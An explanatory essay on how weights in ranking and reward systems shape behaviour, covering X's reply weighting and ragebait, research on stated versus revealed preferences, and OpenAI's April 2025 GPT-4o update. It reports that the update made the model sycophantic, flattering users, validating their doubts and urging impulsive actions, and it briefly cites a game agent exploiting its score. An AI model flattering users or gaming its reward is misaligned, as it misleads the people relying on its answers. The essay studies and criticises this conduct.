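Publishing the weights also lets people who post on X tailor their posts to them. Social Media Today advised brands that the best way to reach more people was to get their posts re-shared. Under the August weights, a re-share counts most when someone copies the link. By late 2026 the code mentioned a check for "copy link bait", according to Mick. X had also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, and says a labelled post gets no credit for the replies it is likely to attract. Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was active, because one switch isn't in the public code. The boat in CoastRunners exploited a fixed score, but a platform's designers have to keep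 revising theirs as users learn how it works.

### Replies from people who object

A high weight on replies reflects what people want only if they reply to posts they want to see. A study of 715 American users of X suggests that they often don't. The researchers asked people about their values in September and October 2024 and collected their feeds with a browser extension, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against people's stated values, while posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect them.

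Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values, and the mismatch appeared in replies. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have a disproportionate effect on what the algorithm showed next. The study was observational, so it can't show that replies caused the mismatch.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave much the same explanation in August 2026. He wrote that predicting replies had contributed the most to "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of these posts. X therefore increased the weight on replies to friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait about tenfold.

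As a made-up example of how the change could work, suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. A stranger's infuriating post has a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of "not interested". The ordinary weight on a reply is 5.

| Post | Likes | Replies | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo, ordinary reply weight | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.075 |
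| Stranger's post, after the 0.75 multiplier | 0.0075 | 0.15 | −0.065 | 0.093 |
| Friend's photo, reply weight of 20 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |

The infuriating post ranks above the friend's photo until the photo gets the higher reply weight. Bier described the increase as a 15-fold boost, but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which quadruples it. The increase applies only to original posts from people who follow each other. A reply to a stranger's post still counts in its favour, whether the reply is friendly or furious.

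X has since turned towards reading time. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that new models will better predict how long people spend on a post and find posts that people read to the end. This signal has a similar weakness, because an outrageous claim can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation can.

### Ranking by what people say they want

A platform can argue that its feed already follows people's preferences because engagement records their choices. Economists call preferences inferred from choices revealed preferences, and those people report when asked stated preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested how far the two diverge on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the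 engagement algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

The table shows the effect of the engagement algorithm compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
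| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the author's | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

Randomised experiments at Twitter had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. Time spent and approval are therefore different measures of what people want, at least for political content.

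Milli and colleagues also simulated a third feed from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and it can't show whether people would have stayed satisfied with the simulated feed, because nobody used it.

Later studies let people shape their own feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which included a study with 141 participants, people configured feeds around values they chose, and a language model judged how strongly each post expressed those values. The resulting rankings were uncorrelated with those of their engagement feeds. This shows that the two rankings differ, but not that people prefer either one.

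In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together an ideal news feed. Their choices differed from an engagement-maximising feed more than random selections did. Participants judged the feed as a whole and tried to balance trustworthiness, relevance and a range of perspectives. A score that adds up predictions for one post at a time can't capture this balance, whatever its weights. X, for example, tries to add balance afterwards by applying a lower multiplier to repeated authors.

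People leave things out when asked what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe a custom feed for BlueSky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics, and the qualities that would make a post welcome or unwelcome. Others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone.

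Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% were neutral. Revising alone produced an almost even split. The people who gained most had left their particular tastes out of the first description. Users who write their own rules therefore omit some of the same things that reward designers do, and questions about specific cases help them. Both feeds were built from stated preferences, so the comparison gives no evidence about engagement ranking.

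Facebook has begun to combine the two approaches. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced that users can tell the ranking system what they want more or less of in ordinary language. The system adds this text to what it has already inferred from likes, comments and viewing, so Meta still has to decide how much weight to give a user's request relative to their past behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

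OpenAI trained ChatGPT on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the language model most people were using in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

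The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes in the update had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

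Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.2 and 0.8. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings signal a weight of w, the candid answer's total reward is 1.0 + 0.2w and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.8w. The flattering answer gets the higher reward once w exceeds about 0.67, even if the ratings signal predicts users' ratings perfectly.

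The ratings came from people, but OpenAI chose how to combine them with the other signals. Neither account gives the weights or explains how the company built the primary signal. When OpenAI's researchers had earlier added hand-weighted rules to a reward model, they saw how much such a choice can matter.

An algorithm could fit the weights on the signals to another set of comparisons, but someone would still have to decide whose comparisons to use and when to collect them. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Weights fitted to those users' immediate reactions would probably have favoured the flattering model too. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked flattery, and it released the update because of the positive test results. It later called this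 the wrong decision and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

Bier's account of X is the closest parallel from 2026 to OpenAI's case. Replies on X and thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI both record real reactions, but each company concluded that it had let momentary reactions count for too much. X responded by changing a weight, while OpenAI restored an earlier model.

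### What outsiders can learn from deployed systems

Deployment exposes incentives to far more people and situations than a laboratory study can. It also has consequences that experiments usually lack, since people who post can gain an audience by exploiting a weight, and companies can lose users by correcting one. Flattery that seemed minor to a few testers became obvious within days once the public used the model.

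Attributing an outcome to a particular weight is much harder. Bier's order-of-magnitude reduction comes from a social media post, and there is no published measure of ragebait or comparison with users who kept the old weight. Even the complete ranking code wouldn't show what effect a weight had. As the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, a change in score affects what people see, which affects how they respond and what the algorithm shows next, so only the company can measure the result, and only if it has run a randomised test. For GPT-4o, outsiders don't have the weights.

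None of these cases compares hand-set weights with weights fitted to users' considered judgements while holding the rest of the system fixed. A platform could make that comparison by randomly assigning users to one set of weights or the other, then asking them weeks later which feed they wanted to keep.
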